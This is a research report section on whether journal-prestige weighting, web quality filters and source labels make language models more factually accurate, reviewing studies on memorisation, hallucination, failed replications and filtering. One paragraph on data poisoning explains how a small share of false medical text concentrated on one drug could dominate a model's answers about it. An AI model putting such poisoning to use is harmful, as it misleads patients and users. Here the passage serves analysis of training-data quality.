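In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how repetition affects what models store by training them on biographies of invented people. Models stored about 2 bits of information per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100 exposures, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

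An exposure is one statement of a fact, so a single pass through a corpus can provide thousands of exposures to a common fact. In their main experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li varied the wording and order of the sentences, so exact repeats were unlikely. After some training on questions about other people, the models could then use most of what they had memorised to answer questions. The same researchers had found in earlier work that a model can memorise a text without being able to answer questions about it.

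This distinction matters because prestige weighting would help little-known findings in prestigious journals most and famous ones least. In the earlier example, a weight of 4 meant 3.1 passes over each paper in a top-tier journal. Suppose one of these papers states its main finding five times. If no other document mentions the finding, the weighting raises its exposures from 5 to about 15. If web pages mention it another 200 times, the total rises from 205 to about 215, an increase of 5%.

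#### Facts that appear only once

Models also make errors about facts that they have barely seen. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a lower limit on these errors for a model fresh from pretraining, even if every training document is true. For arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that can't be worked out from a pattern, and leaving out terms that are usually small,

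$$\text{error rate} \gtrsim \text{singleton rate} - \text{miscalibration}$$

The singleton rate is the share of facts in the training data that appear exactly once. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities are close to the frequencies in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a well-calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This minimum error rate applies less clearly to scientific findings, since a model can predict some of them from related results.

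Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, repeated training examples to make models deliberately miscalibrated, which lowered their error rate. They fine-tuned (further trained) small pretrained models on 10,000 invented biographies. Late in the fine-tuning of one model, T5-small, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times. The share of false statements in the model's freely generated biographies fell by about 40%.

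This is the most direct evidence that repeating a small part of the training text can reduce false statements, but it gives only limited support to prestige weighting. The effect was smaller in GPT-2, which has the same basic design as most current chatbots. Repetition early in GPT-2's fine-tuning cut false statements by 8 to 10%, while repetition at the end increased them. Repetition at both stages had no effect, which is discouraging for a developer who plans to spread the copies of a paper across all of training.

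Every biography also counted as true, so Miao and Kearns could not see what happens when some of the repeated statements are false. They think repetition worked by making models more likely to produce facts they had learned well. That helps when the prompt leaves the topic open, but it helps less when a user asks about a particular drug. When they prompted T5-small for specific facts, its error rate levelled off after the repetition began, whereas without repetition it kept falling slowly.

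### When documents disagree

The two-continuation example also shows what happens when papers contradict each other. Let q be the share of statements on the subject that say drug X improves memory. Each of these pushes the score for "improves memory" up by an amount proportional to 1 − p, and each opposing statement pushes it down by an amount proportional to p. The average push is

$$q(1-p) - (1-q)p = q - p$$

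It reaches zero when p = q, so in this simplified case the model's probability settles at the share of the training text that makes the claim, whether or not the claim is true.

Suppose a top journal published the original finding and ordinary journals published four failed replications. If the five papers are equally long and the developer weights them equally, the ratio of supporting to opposing text is 1 to 4, so the model gives the original finding a probability of 20%. If the developer gives the top journal four times the weight of the others, the ratio becomes 4 to 4 and the probability rises to 50%.

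| Weight of the top journal | Probability of the original claim, four failed replications | Probability of the original claim, one failed replication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 80% |
| 16 | 80% | 94% |

A model that always gives the more probable answer would correctly answer that there is no effect at equal weights. At a weight of 4, both answers would be equally probable, and above 4 the model would answer that the effect exists.

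Four replications is a generous assumption, because replications are very rare, at least in the behavioural sciences, according to *Replication marketplaces would help science to become more self-correcting*. With only one failed replication, giving the original paper a weight of 4 would make the model 80% confident in its finding.

#### Where replications appear

The example also assumes that replications appear in less prestigious journals, which Brembs and colleagues describe as the common pattern. In research on alcoholism and the DRD2 gene, for instance, early studies reported larger effects than later ones and appeared in journals with higher impact factors. Journals that specialise in results that show no effect often have low rank and few readers.

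Prestige weighting would also favour some replications, such as those in the Reproducibility Project, which *Science* published in 2015. But that paper covers about a hundred psychology replications, so it has little space for each one, while each original study has a whole article.

#### Citations after a failed replication

Pretraining data can include a finding in the papers that cite it as well as in the original, so a failed replication could still have a large influence on a model if later authors took notice, but they generally seem not to. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (von Hippel, 2022) followed 98 articles from the Reproducibility Project. Compared with successful replications, failed ones reduced citations to the original by only 5 to 9%, which was not statistically significant. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited an original study also cited the replication.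 *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* (Schafmeister, 2021) also found little change in citations after 95 replications from the same project.

In *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, Clark, Connor and Isch (2023) found a clearer decline in a larger sample. Across 228 papers that failed to replicate, citations were 14% lower than expected from the earlier trend, at about 21 a year instead of 24, and the gap widened over time. Other events, such as related research or criticism of older methods, could have contributed. Even if the failed replications caused the whole decline, the papers still received most of the citations expected.

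These citations can matter more than the journal weight. Suppose the original paper and the four replications each state their conclusion ten times. Another 100 papers mention the subject once each, of which 97 repeat the original finding and 3 report that it failed to replicate. The original claim then has 107 of the 150 statements, or 71%. If the developer gives the original paper a weight of 4 and every other paper a weight of 1, the claim's share rises to 137 of 180, or 76%. The weighting still pushes the model toward the wrong claim, but much less than when there were only five papers, because the citing papers already outnumber the replications.

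Real models can do better than these percentages suggest. A replication paper usually describes the original finding before reporting that it failed to replicate, so a model can learn both facts and give both in its answer. Extra copies of the original paper would leave the replication paper in the training data but add more text that states the finding without mentioning the failed replication.

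#### Small amounts of false medical text

Research on data poisoning, in which someone plants false text in a training corpus, shows that even a small share of false medical text can raise a model's rate of medical errors. Kalai and colleagues cite Alber and colleagues' 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper on data poisoning among their evidence that models reproduce errors from their training data.

A small share of the whole corpus can be a large share of the text on one subject. If false text makes up one in every 100,000 tokens of a trillion-token corpus, that is 10 million tokens, the equivalent of 1,000 papers of 10,000 tokens each. If all of it concerned one drug, it could outweigh everything else in the corpus about that drug. Errors in prestigious journals are less concentrated than this because they are spread over many subjects. Even so, a weighting scheme that barely changes the overall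 mix could change a model's answer about a particular treatment.

### Source labels

A developer could attach a source label to every paper instead of repeating papers from some journals. The model could then learn that text from some sources is more useful for predicting other text.

Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether labels help a model retain useful facts amid junk. One-eighth of the training text described people who each appeared 100 times. The other seven-eighths, the junk, described people who rarely appeared more than once. The junk cut the useful knowledge that models stored by a factor of up to 20. Adding the same special token to the start of every useful document reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

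More exposure also helped. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained without labels until each useful fact had appeared 300 times instead of 100, the loss shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 3. This is one of the better arguments for upweighting, since it suggests that tripling the exposures can sometimes have a much larger effect than the trivia results imply. However, most scientific findings appear far fewer than 100 times, and the models were small and trained close to their limits.

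The experiment also defined useful facts as those repeated often, regardless of whether they were true. A rarely cited failed replication in an obscure journal would resemble the junk more than the useful facts. Labels that help a model concentrate on frequently repeated facts could make it learn less from papers that correct the false ones.

#### Labels on real web pages

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tried labels on ordinary web text in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. Their method, MeCo, puts each page's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text. The model is trained to predict the text with the domain as context, but not to predict the domain itself. They remove the labels for the last 10% of training so that the model also works without them.

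A MeCo model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7 on ten tests, compared with 55.7 for an ordinary model. Ordinary training took 240 billion tokens to match it. On TruthfulQA, the benchmark of common misconceptions, MeCo's labels raised the score from 35.2 to 38.5, while the extra 80 billion tokens raised it to 37.8. But Gao and colleagues trained each model only once and used at most 1,000 questions per test, so each TruthfulQA score has a margin of error of about 3 points.

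A label can also affect answers if the user puts it before a question. On a test of common-sense questions, the MeCo model scored 54.7% with no label, 60.9% with the domain of a trivia site and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Labels still improved training when Gao and colleagues replaced the domains with meaningless codes, so they concluded that labels mainly help by grouping documents from the same source.

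#### Learning which sources are dependable

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested reliability more directly. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements about who each made-up name stood for, and on questions and answers about the same names. Each statement began with one of two tags, which were random strings. Statements with the first tag always agreed with the answers, and those with the second never did.

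The researchers then trained the model on statements about new names, with no questions or answers to show which statements were right. The model's later answers relied more on new statements with the first tag than on those with the second. Ordinary training had changed how much the model learned from each source, though nobody had told it what the tags meant. The effect was small but statistically significant, noticeable only in models with at least 1 billion parameters, and tended to be stronger in larger ones.

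In another version, statements with one tag were true only 95% of the time, and statements with the other were false only 95% of the time. False statements with the usually reliable tag then influenced the model more than true statements with the usually unreliable one. If journal names worked the same way, a prestigious journal's good record could make the model more likely to adopt its occasional false findings, even when an obscure journal had published the correction.

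"Reliable" here means consistent with the rest of the training data. If hundreds of papers repeat a false finding from a famous journal, the journal will look reliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that common misunderstandings could mislead a model in this way. They used only artificial data, and they could not explain why an unfamiliar tag worked better than the reliable one in one test.

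*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) suggests that a model may not need explicit labels. Its hypothesis is that truthful writers share features a model can recognise, so a model given text in the style of the BBC may continue it as a truthful writer would. The researchers could predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer would be truthful, but they left open whether the model was responding to truth or only to style. This distinction matters for scientific papers because paper mills imitate the style of genuine research.

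#### Labels compared with extra weight

In the example with one original finding and four failed replications, upweighting changes the ratio of statements from 1:4 to 1:1. Labeling the statements by journal leaves the ratio at 1:4, but lets the model learn that the top journal reported an effect and the other journals did not. A user could then ask what each source found. If the question doesn't mention a source, the simple calculation still gives the original claim a probability of 20%, unless the model has learned to rely more on the top journal's label.

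Labels also take up only a few tokens, so the developer doesn't have to drop ordinary papers to fit them in. If the developer has misjudged which journals are reliable, a model trained with labels can still learn from the rest of the corpus that the ranking is wrong, whereas upweighting skews the training data toward the wrong journals. Labels therefore look safer, although none of these experiments used journal names or tested disputed scientific findings.

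### What later training and search can change

Before releasing a pretrained model, developers usually train it further to follow instructions, answer helpfully and avoid harmful or false statements. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that this post-training makes models repeat fewer conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, even though the false claims remain in the pretraining data.

Post-training is less likely to correct an obscure error than a well-known one, because the people who write or grade the examples have to know that the claim is wrong. They will know that vaccines do not cause autism, but few will know that a particular memory experiment failed to replicate or that a drug's true effect is half the published one. These obscure errors are also the ones that prestige weighting is most likely to change.

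#### Abstention

Developers can also train or instruct a model to say "I don't know" when it is unsure, but accuracy scores discourage this. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so that answering raises the model's expected score only if its chance of being right exceeds t.

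Under this rule, abstention can prevent a false answer when prestige weighting makes the model unsure, but not when it makes the model confidently wrong. Suppose the threshold is 75%, so that a wrong answer loses three points, and the model's confidence matches the percentages in the earlier table. With equal weights and four failed replications, the model is 80% confident that the drug has no effect, and correctly says so. At a weight of 4, its confidence falls to 50% and it abstains. The user no longer gets the correct answer, but the model hasn't said anything false. At a weight of 16, the model is 80% confident that the drug works, so it gives the wrong answer.

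Instructions alone can greatly reduce unsupported answers when evidence is missing. In a 50-question test of three older OpenAI models, *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports that telling the models to abstain without adequate evidence cut unsupported answers to zero for two of them and to 6% for the third. The first two also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. The third, GPT-3.5, still had trouble when the evidence conflicted, as it does after a failed replication.

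#### Search

A model that searches the web or a database before answering depends less on what it memorised. Kandpal and colleagues found in 2022 that giving models a relevant document greatly reduced, but did not eliminate, their greater accuracy on common facts than on rare ones. Search can therefore override the effect of reweighting the pretraining data if it finds the right paper.

A web search may not turn up a failed replication. It could easily return the famous original or some of the many papers that cite it without mentioning the replication. Von Hippel recommends that databases and search engines give replications higher priority, which would help models as well as researchers. Kalai and colleagues note that when a search finds no clear answer, a model optimised for accuracy scores still has an incentive to guess.

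A developer who wants to know whether prestige weighting works should test the model twice. The first test, run without search right after pretraining, would show whether the weighting changed what the model learned. The second, run with search after post-training, would show whether any of that change remains in the answers users see.

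## What quality filters have done for factual accuracy

Developers have much more experience filtering web pages than weighting journals. Their filters clearly raise models' scores on exam questions. It is much less certain that the filters also make models say fewer false things, because most of the studies didn't measure that.

### How a classifier scores a page

Most modern filters use a classifier, and developers build and test one in five steps:

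1. Choose positive examples, meaning documents that represent good text, such as Wikipedia articles or clear answers to questions.
2. Train a classifier to tell these documents apart from random web pages.
3. Score every page in the corpus with the classifier.
4. Keep the pages above a threshold, such as the top 10%.
5. Train two models that differ only in whether their text went through the filter, and compare their test scores.

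Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, an Apple study first titled "The Data-Quality Illusion", give a formula for the score that an ideal classifier would assign to a page x:

$$s(x) = \frac{p_H(x)}{p_H(x) + p_L(x)}$$

Here p_H is how common such a page is among the positive examples, and p_L is how common it is among ordinary web pages. A page scores well if it is common among the positive examples and rare among ordinary web pages.

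Suppose health pages written in a certain clear style make up 2% of the positive examples and 0.1% of the web. Their score is 0.02 ÷ 0.021, or about 0.95. If one in ten of these pages is false in both collections, the true pages make up 1.8% of the positive examples and 0.09% of the web, and the false ones make up 0.2% and 0.01%. Both ratios are 20 to 1, so true and false pages get the same score.

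A quality classifier scores true pages higher than similar false ones only if false pages are rarer among its positive examples than among similar pages on the web, and if it can detect the difference from the wording. Many classifiers rely on single words and word pairs, so they would give nearly the same score to two long articles that differ only in whether a drug "lowers" or "raises" a risk.

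### What the 2024 filters improved

Two filters from 2024 became standard points of comparison. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) had the language model Llama 3 70B rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They told it to focus on primary and middle school knowledge to avoid favouring very technical pages such as research abstracts. They then trained a small classifier to reproduce the ratings and kept the pages that scored at least 3. The result, FineWeb-Edu, contains 1.3 trillion of the original 15 trillion tokens.

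To test the filter, the researchers trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens. Filtering raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, which uses questions from school science exams.

Repeated exposure to textbook facts could by itself explain these gains, even if the filtered pages are no more truthful than the rest. The 350 billion training tokens are 2.3% of the original collection but 27% of FineWeb-Edu, so the filtered model trained on about 11.5 times as much educational text.

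*DataComp-LM* (DCLM; Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a testbed for comparing datasets with the same model design and training procedure. Its best filter kept the top 10% of pages. In models with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens, this filter raised MMLU accuracy from 25.5% to 38.3%. It also raised CORE, an average over 22 tests, from 39.7 to 44.1, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100.

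The choice of positive examples mattered a great deal. Li and colleagues compared several sets at a lower learning rate, which reduced all the scores:

| Positive examples | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None (no classifier) | 38.3 | 25.4% |
| Answers to instructions and questions | 41.0 | 29.2% |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0% |
| Web pages popular on Reddit | 34.7 | 25.0% |
| Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit | 37.5 | 24.4% |

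The winning set of example texts combined a collection of instructions and answers with highly rated explanations from a Reddit forum called "Explain Like I'm Five". Wikipedia is more trusted than either source, but using it as the example of good text gave a lower CORE score than using no classifier.

#### Knowledge, recall and false claims

MMLU offers four options per question, so random guessing scores about 25%. If a model has learned a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected accuracy is 25% + 75% × k. By this estimate, the model that scored 38.3% had learned about 18% of the answers, guessed another 21% correctly, and got about 62% wrong. Training on filtered data had given it a good deal of exam knowledge. But MMLU has no "I don't know" option, so the score can't show whether the filter made the model more truthful.

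Li and colleagues' full set of 53 tests includes some that come closer to measuring truthfulness. It has trivia questions without answer options, which test recall, and 219 questions on telling popular misconceptions from the truth. It doesn't include TruthfulQA or SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions. Their main comparisons of filters report averages, which can hide a change in truthfulness. A 20-point gain on the misconceptions test would raise the 53-test average by less than 0.4 points.

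### Whether filter scores track truth

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, tested whether a quality filter favours factual text. They rebuilt the filter for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, from its published description. The filter's examples of high-quality text were Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit. They then used it to score about 9,900 articles from news outlets rated high for factual reliability and 7,700 from outlets rated low.

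The scores of the two groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.085). With this many articles, that p-value means the filter would have kept nearly the same share of each group at any threshold, within about 2 percentage points, so it would not have been an effective way to remove unreliable news. However, the ratings apply to whole outlets, and an unreliable outlet can publish accurate articles, so a comparison of individual articles might have found a larger gap.

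Topic and style had much larger effects. Among opinion pieces in US high school newspapers, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 percentage points higher than one about food. Doubling an article's length added 9 points. For essays from an English exam, grades correlated with the filter's score at only 0.12, while the essay question had a very large effect on the score.

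Newer classifiers work on the same principle as the GPT-3 filter. Nait Saada and colleagues found that filtering improved accuracy on ARC's easier questions but often made models worse at predicting the positive examples. They attribute this to the ratio in the formula. A strict threshold favours pages that are very unlike ordinary web text. These pages match only part of the positive set, and that part resembles the benchmark questions.

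In one experiment, the researchers built a positive set large enough to train on directly. A model trained on that set reached 50.1% accuracy, while a model trained on web pages that a new classifier selected using the same set reached 53.8%. The researchers conclude that filtering helps mainly by removing bad text. Their tests covered exam knowledge and the ability to judge which of two answers is better, and did not measure whether the filtered models made fewer false claims.

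#### How much false text there is to remove

Filtering out false pages can make a model more truthful only if there are enough of them to matter. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, looked for such pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They searched for keywords from MMLU questions and had GPT-5-mini judge whether each page supported or refuted the correct answer.

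| Subject | Supporting pages per question | Refuting pages per question |
|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 |

In medical genetics, about 92% of the pages that took a position were right. By the simple calculation in the previous section, a model would be 92% confident in the correct answer without filtering. Halving the number of refuting pages would raise that confidence only to 96%. This suggests that filters improve exam scores mainly by giving models more relevant text, since there is little false text on these subjects to remove.

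The averages could hide questions on which most pages are wrong, and Mohri and colleagues call the study "very brief". MMLU's questions also mostly cover settled knowledge. The balance of correct to incorrect pages can be far worse for a research finding that failed to replicate, as the previous section showed.

#### Filtering claims instead of documents

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) describes a way to filter fine-tuning data specifically for factuality. The researchers start with documents written by people or generated by a model, remove the claims that a filter marks as incorrect, and merge the rest into a training set. They then fine-tune models on it and measure how often the models hallucinate. The paper concludes in its subtitle that "models' internal beliefs can improve factuality".

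This method can remove a false sentence from a document and keep the sound parts, which neither a quality classifier nor a journal score can do. But it applies to fine-tuning, where the training set is far smaller than a pretraining corpus. Like post-training, it is also limited because obscure errors are hard to recognise.

### Models trained on textbook-like text

Microsoft's Phi models take the idea of educational data further. According to Li and colleagues, Microsoft used OpenAI's GPT models to write synthetic textbooks for them. Penedo and colleagues note that Phi-3, from 2024, also learned from web pages that a classifier had selected for educational content.

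Li and colleagues ran their tests on a 7-billion-parameter version of Phi-3 and on Meta's Llama 3 8B, a model of similar size:

| Test | Phi-3 | Llama 3 8B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 69.9 | 66.2 | 3.7 |
| CORE (22 tests) | 61.0 | 57.6 | 3.4 |
| All 53 tests | 57.9 | 46.3 | 11.6 |

Phi-3's lead is much larger on the full set, which adds many tests of arithmetic, algebra and logic. This is consistent with textbook-like data helping reasoning more than knowledge. The evidence is weak because the two models differ in many ways besides their data, and the full set also adds other tests, including trivia.

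Models trained mostly on textbooks are likely to be weaker at recalling facts than their reasoning scores suggest. A textbook explains a common idea from several angles but leaves out most minor people, places and studies, and Kandpal and colleagues found that models recall facts poorly when few training documents mention them. Such a model could therefore reason well about a clinical trial that a user describes, yet be unable to say what a little-known trial found. An average of arithmetic and trivia scores can rise while recall gets worse, so developers need to look at the two scores separately.

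### What filtering removes

FineWeb-Edu leaves out more than 90% of the original text. Penedo and colleagues found that it contains a larger share of pages on education, history and politics than the original, and a smaller share on business, law, entertainment and travel. The model trained on it was better at predicting text from Wikipedia, academic papers and computer code, but worse on most social media and general web pages. Penedo and colleagues chose a filtering threshold of 3 as the best compromise between performance on knowledge tests and on others such as HellaSwag, which tests common sense about everyday situations.

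Filtering is most likely to remove rare facts. Suppose a developer trains on everything that passes the filter, and each page has the same 8.7% chance of passing (1.3 ÷ 15). If a fact appears on 20 pages, there is a 16% chance that none of them passes. If it appears on only five, the chance is 64%. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that a looser threshold, a minimum score of 2, keeps 5.4 trillion tokens, which would cut the risk for a fact on five pages to about 11%. The risk would be higher at either threshold for a fact found mainly on business or travel pages.

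Web filters can also give scientific papers low scores. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) found that a classifier Google had used for its own models rated biomedical and other academic papers as low quality. But Parmar and colleagues found that their classifier was more likely to give a high rating to web pages about science and health than to pages on most other subjects. These results are compatible if the classifiers favour readable explanations over technical writing. A developer who ran a general web filter over a collection of papers might remove much of the original research and keep articles that popularise it.

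Longpre and colleagues also measured how filtering affected models with 1.5 billion parameters. It improved most categories of question answering by 1 to 6%, even though it removed at least 10% of the training text. The mildest filter worked best on average, but stricter ones still beat no filter. The researchers fine-tuned every model on each task before testing it, so the scores reflect how well the models could learn the tasks more than which claims they would make unprompted.

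The researchers found a clearer trade-off when they filtered out toxic text, such as insults and threats. The models produced less toxic text but also became worse at recognising it. Similarly, a model trained on few badly designed studies might repeat fewer of their claims but be less able to explain what was wrong with them.

#### Whether large models still need filters

Mohri and colleagues argue that filtering eventually becomes unnecessary. They took 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and compared the full sample with five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. Small models did better with filtering, but in models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered text gave the lowest prediction error after enough training. Larger models also benefited from extra web pages whose words the researchers had shuffled.

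This seems to contradict Fang and colleagues, who found that ten passes over the best tenth of a web corpus beat one pass over the whole. The results differ mainly because Fang and colleagues held the amount of training fixed, while Mohri and colleagues asked which data would give the best result with unlimited computing power. For their full 240-trillion-token archive, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered data would overtake data selected by a standard filter at about 10³⁰ operations. That is roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far, so filters should stay useful for some time.

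Their result also has an exception that matters more for scientific papers than for web pages. A large model can learn to treat random strings and scrambled sentences separately because they look different from good text, but false statements in well-written text are harder to separate. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model trained on enough copies of "The capital of France is Copenhagen" would learn the wrong capital. They say they found little such text on the web, but a wrong paper in a good journal fits the description closely because it is formal, informative and very similar to a correct one.

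### How far the comparison with journals goes

It is easier to improve a web crawl by filtering it than to improve a scientific collection by ranking journals. If 40% of the pages in a crawl are advertisements, menus and garbled text, a filter that removes them all raises the useful share from 60% to 100%. If only 1% of the papers in a scientific collection are similarly unusable, the same filter raises the useful share from 99% to 100%. Any further benefit from ranking journals would have to come from differences in how often their findings are true, and those differences are small or uncertain in most fields.

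An experiment by Li and colleagues resembles prestige weighting more closely, because it ranked websites by PageRank, the algorithm that inspired SCImago's journal score. PageRank scores a site highly if other high-scoring sites link to it. They divided their web text into fifths by rank and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each. The model trained on the top fifth had the lowest CORE score, 26.1, and the other four scored between 26.3 and 27.3. A model trained on a random sample from all five scored 27.8.

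The gaps are small, and Li and colleagues say they couldn't fully explore how much scores vary between training runs. But the results show no sign that links from prestigious sites identify better training text. The mixed sample beat each individual tier, which suggests that variety matters more than rank. Prestige weighting would lose less variety than training on a single tier if it kept some papers from every tier. A link to a website is also a different kind of endorsement from a citation in a paper.

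Fang and colleagues tested another measure of popularity, how often a page is duplicated. They kept only pages that appeared at least seven times in a filtered web corpus, then removed the extra copies. Compared with a random sample, this raised the CORE score from 44.4 to 45.8 but lowered MMLU from 42.2% to 40.0%. Frequently copied pages may be better written or more useful, but cover less of the academic knowledge that MMLU tests.

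Expert opinion was also not a reliable guide to which text improves a model most. Li and colleagues asked 16 AI graduate students and professors to judge whether about 500 web pages would be useful for training, and the raters agreed with one another 71% of the time. The automated filter that best matched their majority verdicts produced a model with a CORE score of about 28.5, while several simpler classifiers that matched them less well produced models that scored above 31. The raters were judging usefulness, not truth, so they might have done better at spotting false claims.

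Adding trusted sources helped only when the rest of the data was poor. Li and colleagues replaced a third of the web text in several datasets with Wikipedia, books, arXiv papers, code and answers from question-and-answer sites. This raised the CORE score by 1.4 to 2.2 points for three loosely filtered datasets, but lowered it by 1.2 points for their best one. If the same holds for science, a journal's reputation would be most useful for filtering a collection full of junk, and much less useful once a developer has removed the junk by other means. The tests may undervalue sources such as arXiv, because few of them cover current research.

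Parmar and colleagues found no benefit from selecting web pages that resemble scientific writing. Choosing pages similar to Wikipedia and books raised the average score on general tests of reading and common sense from 54.30 to 54.71, while choosing pages similar to arXiv papers and text from the US National Institutes of Health lowered it to 53.71. Differences this small could be due to chance, and these tests are a poor measure of scientific knowledge.

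Web filters also change far more of the training data than prestige weighting would. FineWeb-Edu replaced about 91% of the text in the original mix and raised MMLU by 4 points. In the report's earlier worked example, giving top-tier journals a weight of 4 replaces only about 1% of the training text. Even if prestige weighting worked as well per token as FineWeb-Edu, one of the most successful web filters, it would raise MMLU by only about 0.05 points, assuming gains are proportional to the share of text replaced. A gain that small would be impossible to detect, because MMLU has roughly 14,000 questions, which gives a single score a margin of error of around 0.8 points.

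## Experiments that chose scientific text by journal rank or citations

Only one published experiment seems to have compared a model trained on papers from high-ranking journals with the same model trained on randomly chosen papers. Laï-king and Paroubek ran it in 2024 and found almost no difference, but they used a small, old model and did not test whether it made true statements.

### Abstracts from high-ranking journals

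Laï-king and Paroubek continued the pretraining of BERT-base, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words rather than writing text. They took English abstracts from PubMed, totaling 15.9 billion tokens, and ranked them by their journals' h-index or SJR. They then trained nine versions of the model on different subsets, two of which they chose at random.

Every model trained for the same number of steps, equal to one pass over the whole collection. A model with half of the abstracts therefore trained on each one about twice, and a model with a quarter about four times. The random subsets had the same amount of repetition, so they make a fair comparison.

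The researchers then fine-tuned each version on 11 datasets from BLURB, a set of biomedical language tests. These are the average scores, with each type of task counting equally:

| Abstracts used | A quarter of the collection | Half of the collection |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 78.56 | 78.55 |
| Top by h-index | 78.25 | 78.64 |
| Middle by h-index | 78.59 | 78.53 |
| Top by SJR | 78.53 | 78.46 |
| Middle by SJR | 78.41 | not tested |

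BERT-base scored 75.89 without the extra training. Biomedical text therefore added at least 2.3 points, while the choice of abstracts changed the score by at most 0.4. The top half by h-index scored highest, but only 0.09 above the random half. The top quarter by h-index had the lowest score of any subset, although a stricter selection should have helped more if prestige helped. Even that result could be due to chance, because Laï-king and Paroubek pretrained only one model on each subset.

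Most of the tests would also fail to detect a change in truthfulness. In five of the 11 datasets, the task is to mark the names of diseases, chemicals, genes and the like, which a model can learn as well from an abstract with a false conclusion as from one with a true conclusion. PubMedQA, a set of yes/no/maybe questions about research papers, comes closest to testing scientific claims. All nine versions scored about 55% on it, as did the original BERT-base. A model could get the same score by always answering "yes".

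The experiment did not test full papers, text-generating models or truthfulness. Full papers might give a different result, since an abstract includes few of the methods that could distinguish a careful study from a careless one. Laï-king and Paroubek suggest trying full papers because each document would then influence the model more.

Touchent, Godey and de la Clergerie (2025), in *Biomed-Enriched*, used full papers and a text-generating model but did not select text by journal rank. They continued the pretraining of OLMo2-7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3, on several versions of a biomedical collection, using 33.6 billion training tokens each time. Removing paragraphs that a classifier rated low in educational value barely changed the average score on nine medical tests, from 60.4 to 60.3.

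Repeating clinical articles ten times raised accuracy on professional medicine questions from 59.9% to 64.0%, but lowered the average across nine tests to 58.7. Upweighting top medical journals could have the same effect just by adding clinical research, so an experiment on prestige has to keep the mix of subjects the same.

### Galactica

In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) describe the training data for Meta's science model, a corpus of 106 billion tokens, 83% of it from scientific papers. They mention their filter against low-impact journals when describing the full texts they took from Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine. If they used the filter only on those texts, which supplied 18 billion tokens, it applied to about 17% of the corpus. The largest source of papers was arXiv, with 35 billion tokens from preprints, which have no impact factor.

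Taylor and colleagues tested Galactica on TruthfulQA's 817 questions about common misconceptions. The largest version, with 120 billion parameters, chose the true answer 26% of the time. Two general models of the period, OPT and BLOOM, scored 21% and 19% with about 175 billion parameters each. Taylor and colleagues noted that Galactica scored low despite its curated corpus, and took this as a sign that poor data was not the only reason models struggled with the test.

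These scores can't isolate the effect of the filter. Galactica's corpus differed from the other models' in almost every respect and included practice questions and worked solutions. Smaller versions of Galactica, with up to 6.7 billion parameters, scored only 19% after training on the same filtered papers. Measuring the filter's effect would require training a second Galactica without the filter but otherwise identical.

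Another of their experiments suggests that extra copies of the most famous papers would do little. They asked a 6.7-billion-parameter model to name the source papers for machine-learning methods. It was right 14% of the time for papers cited once in the corpus and 79% of the time for papers cited at least 500 times. The model could already name most of the highly cited papers, although they may also have been easier to identify.

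Meta released a public demo of Galactica in November 2022 and soon withdrew it. Critics feared that people would use it to produce fake papers, and some reported that it generated hate speech, according to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that the feared misuse of language models had largely not happened, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Meta released and quickly withdrew a demo of its Galactica language model*. The episode is not evidence against the journal filter, because a model trained only on sound papers could still write a convincing fake.

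The developers of Meditron, a medical model from 2023, may also have used journal rank, but accounts of its data differ. Touchent and colleagues report that the developers scored articles partly by journal reputation and citations, then removed low-scoring articles and repeated high-scoring ones. But the developers' own paper, *MEDITRON-70B* (Hernández Cano, Romanou and colleagues, 2023), does not mention journal scores in its main description of the data. They collected about 4.9 million full papers and trained on roughly that many, so they can't have removed a large share.

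### Tests that used citation counts

Three studies from 2025 used citation counts, but none of them tested whether training on highly cited papers makes a model more truthful.

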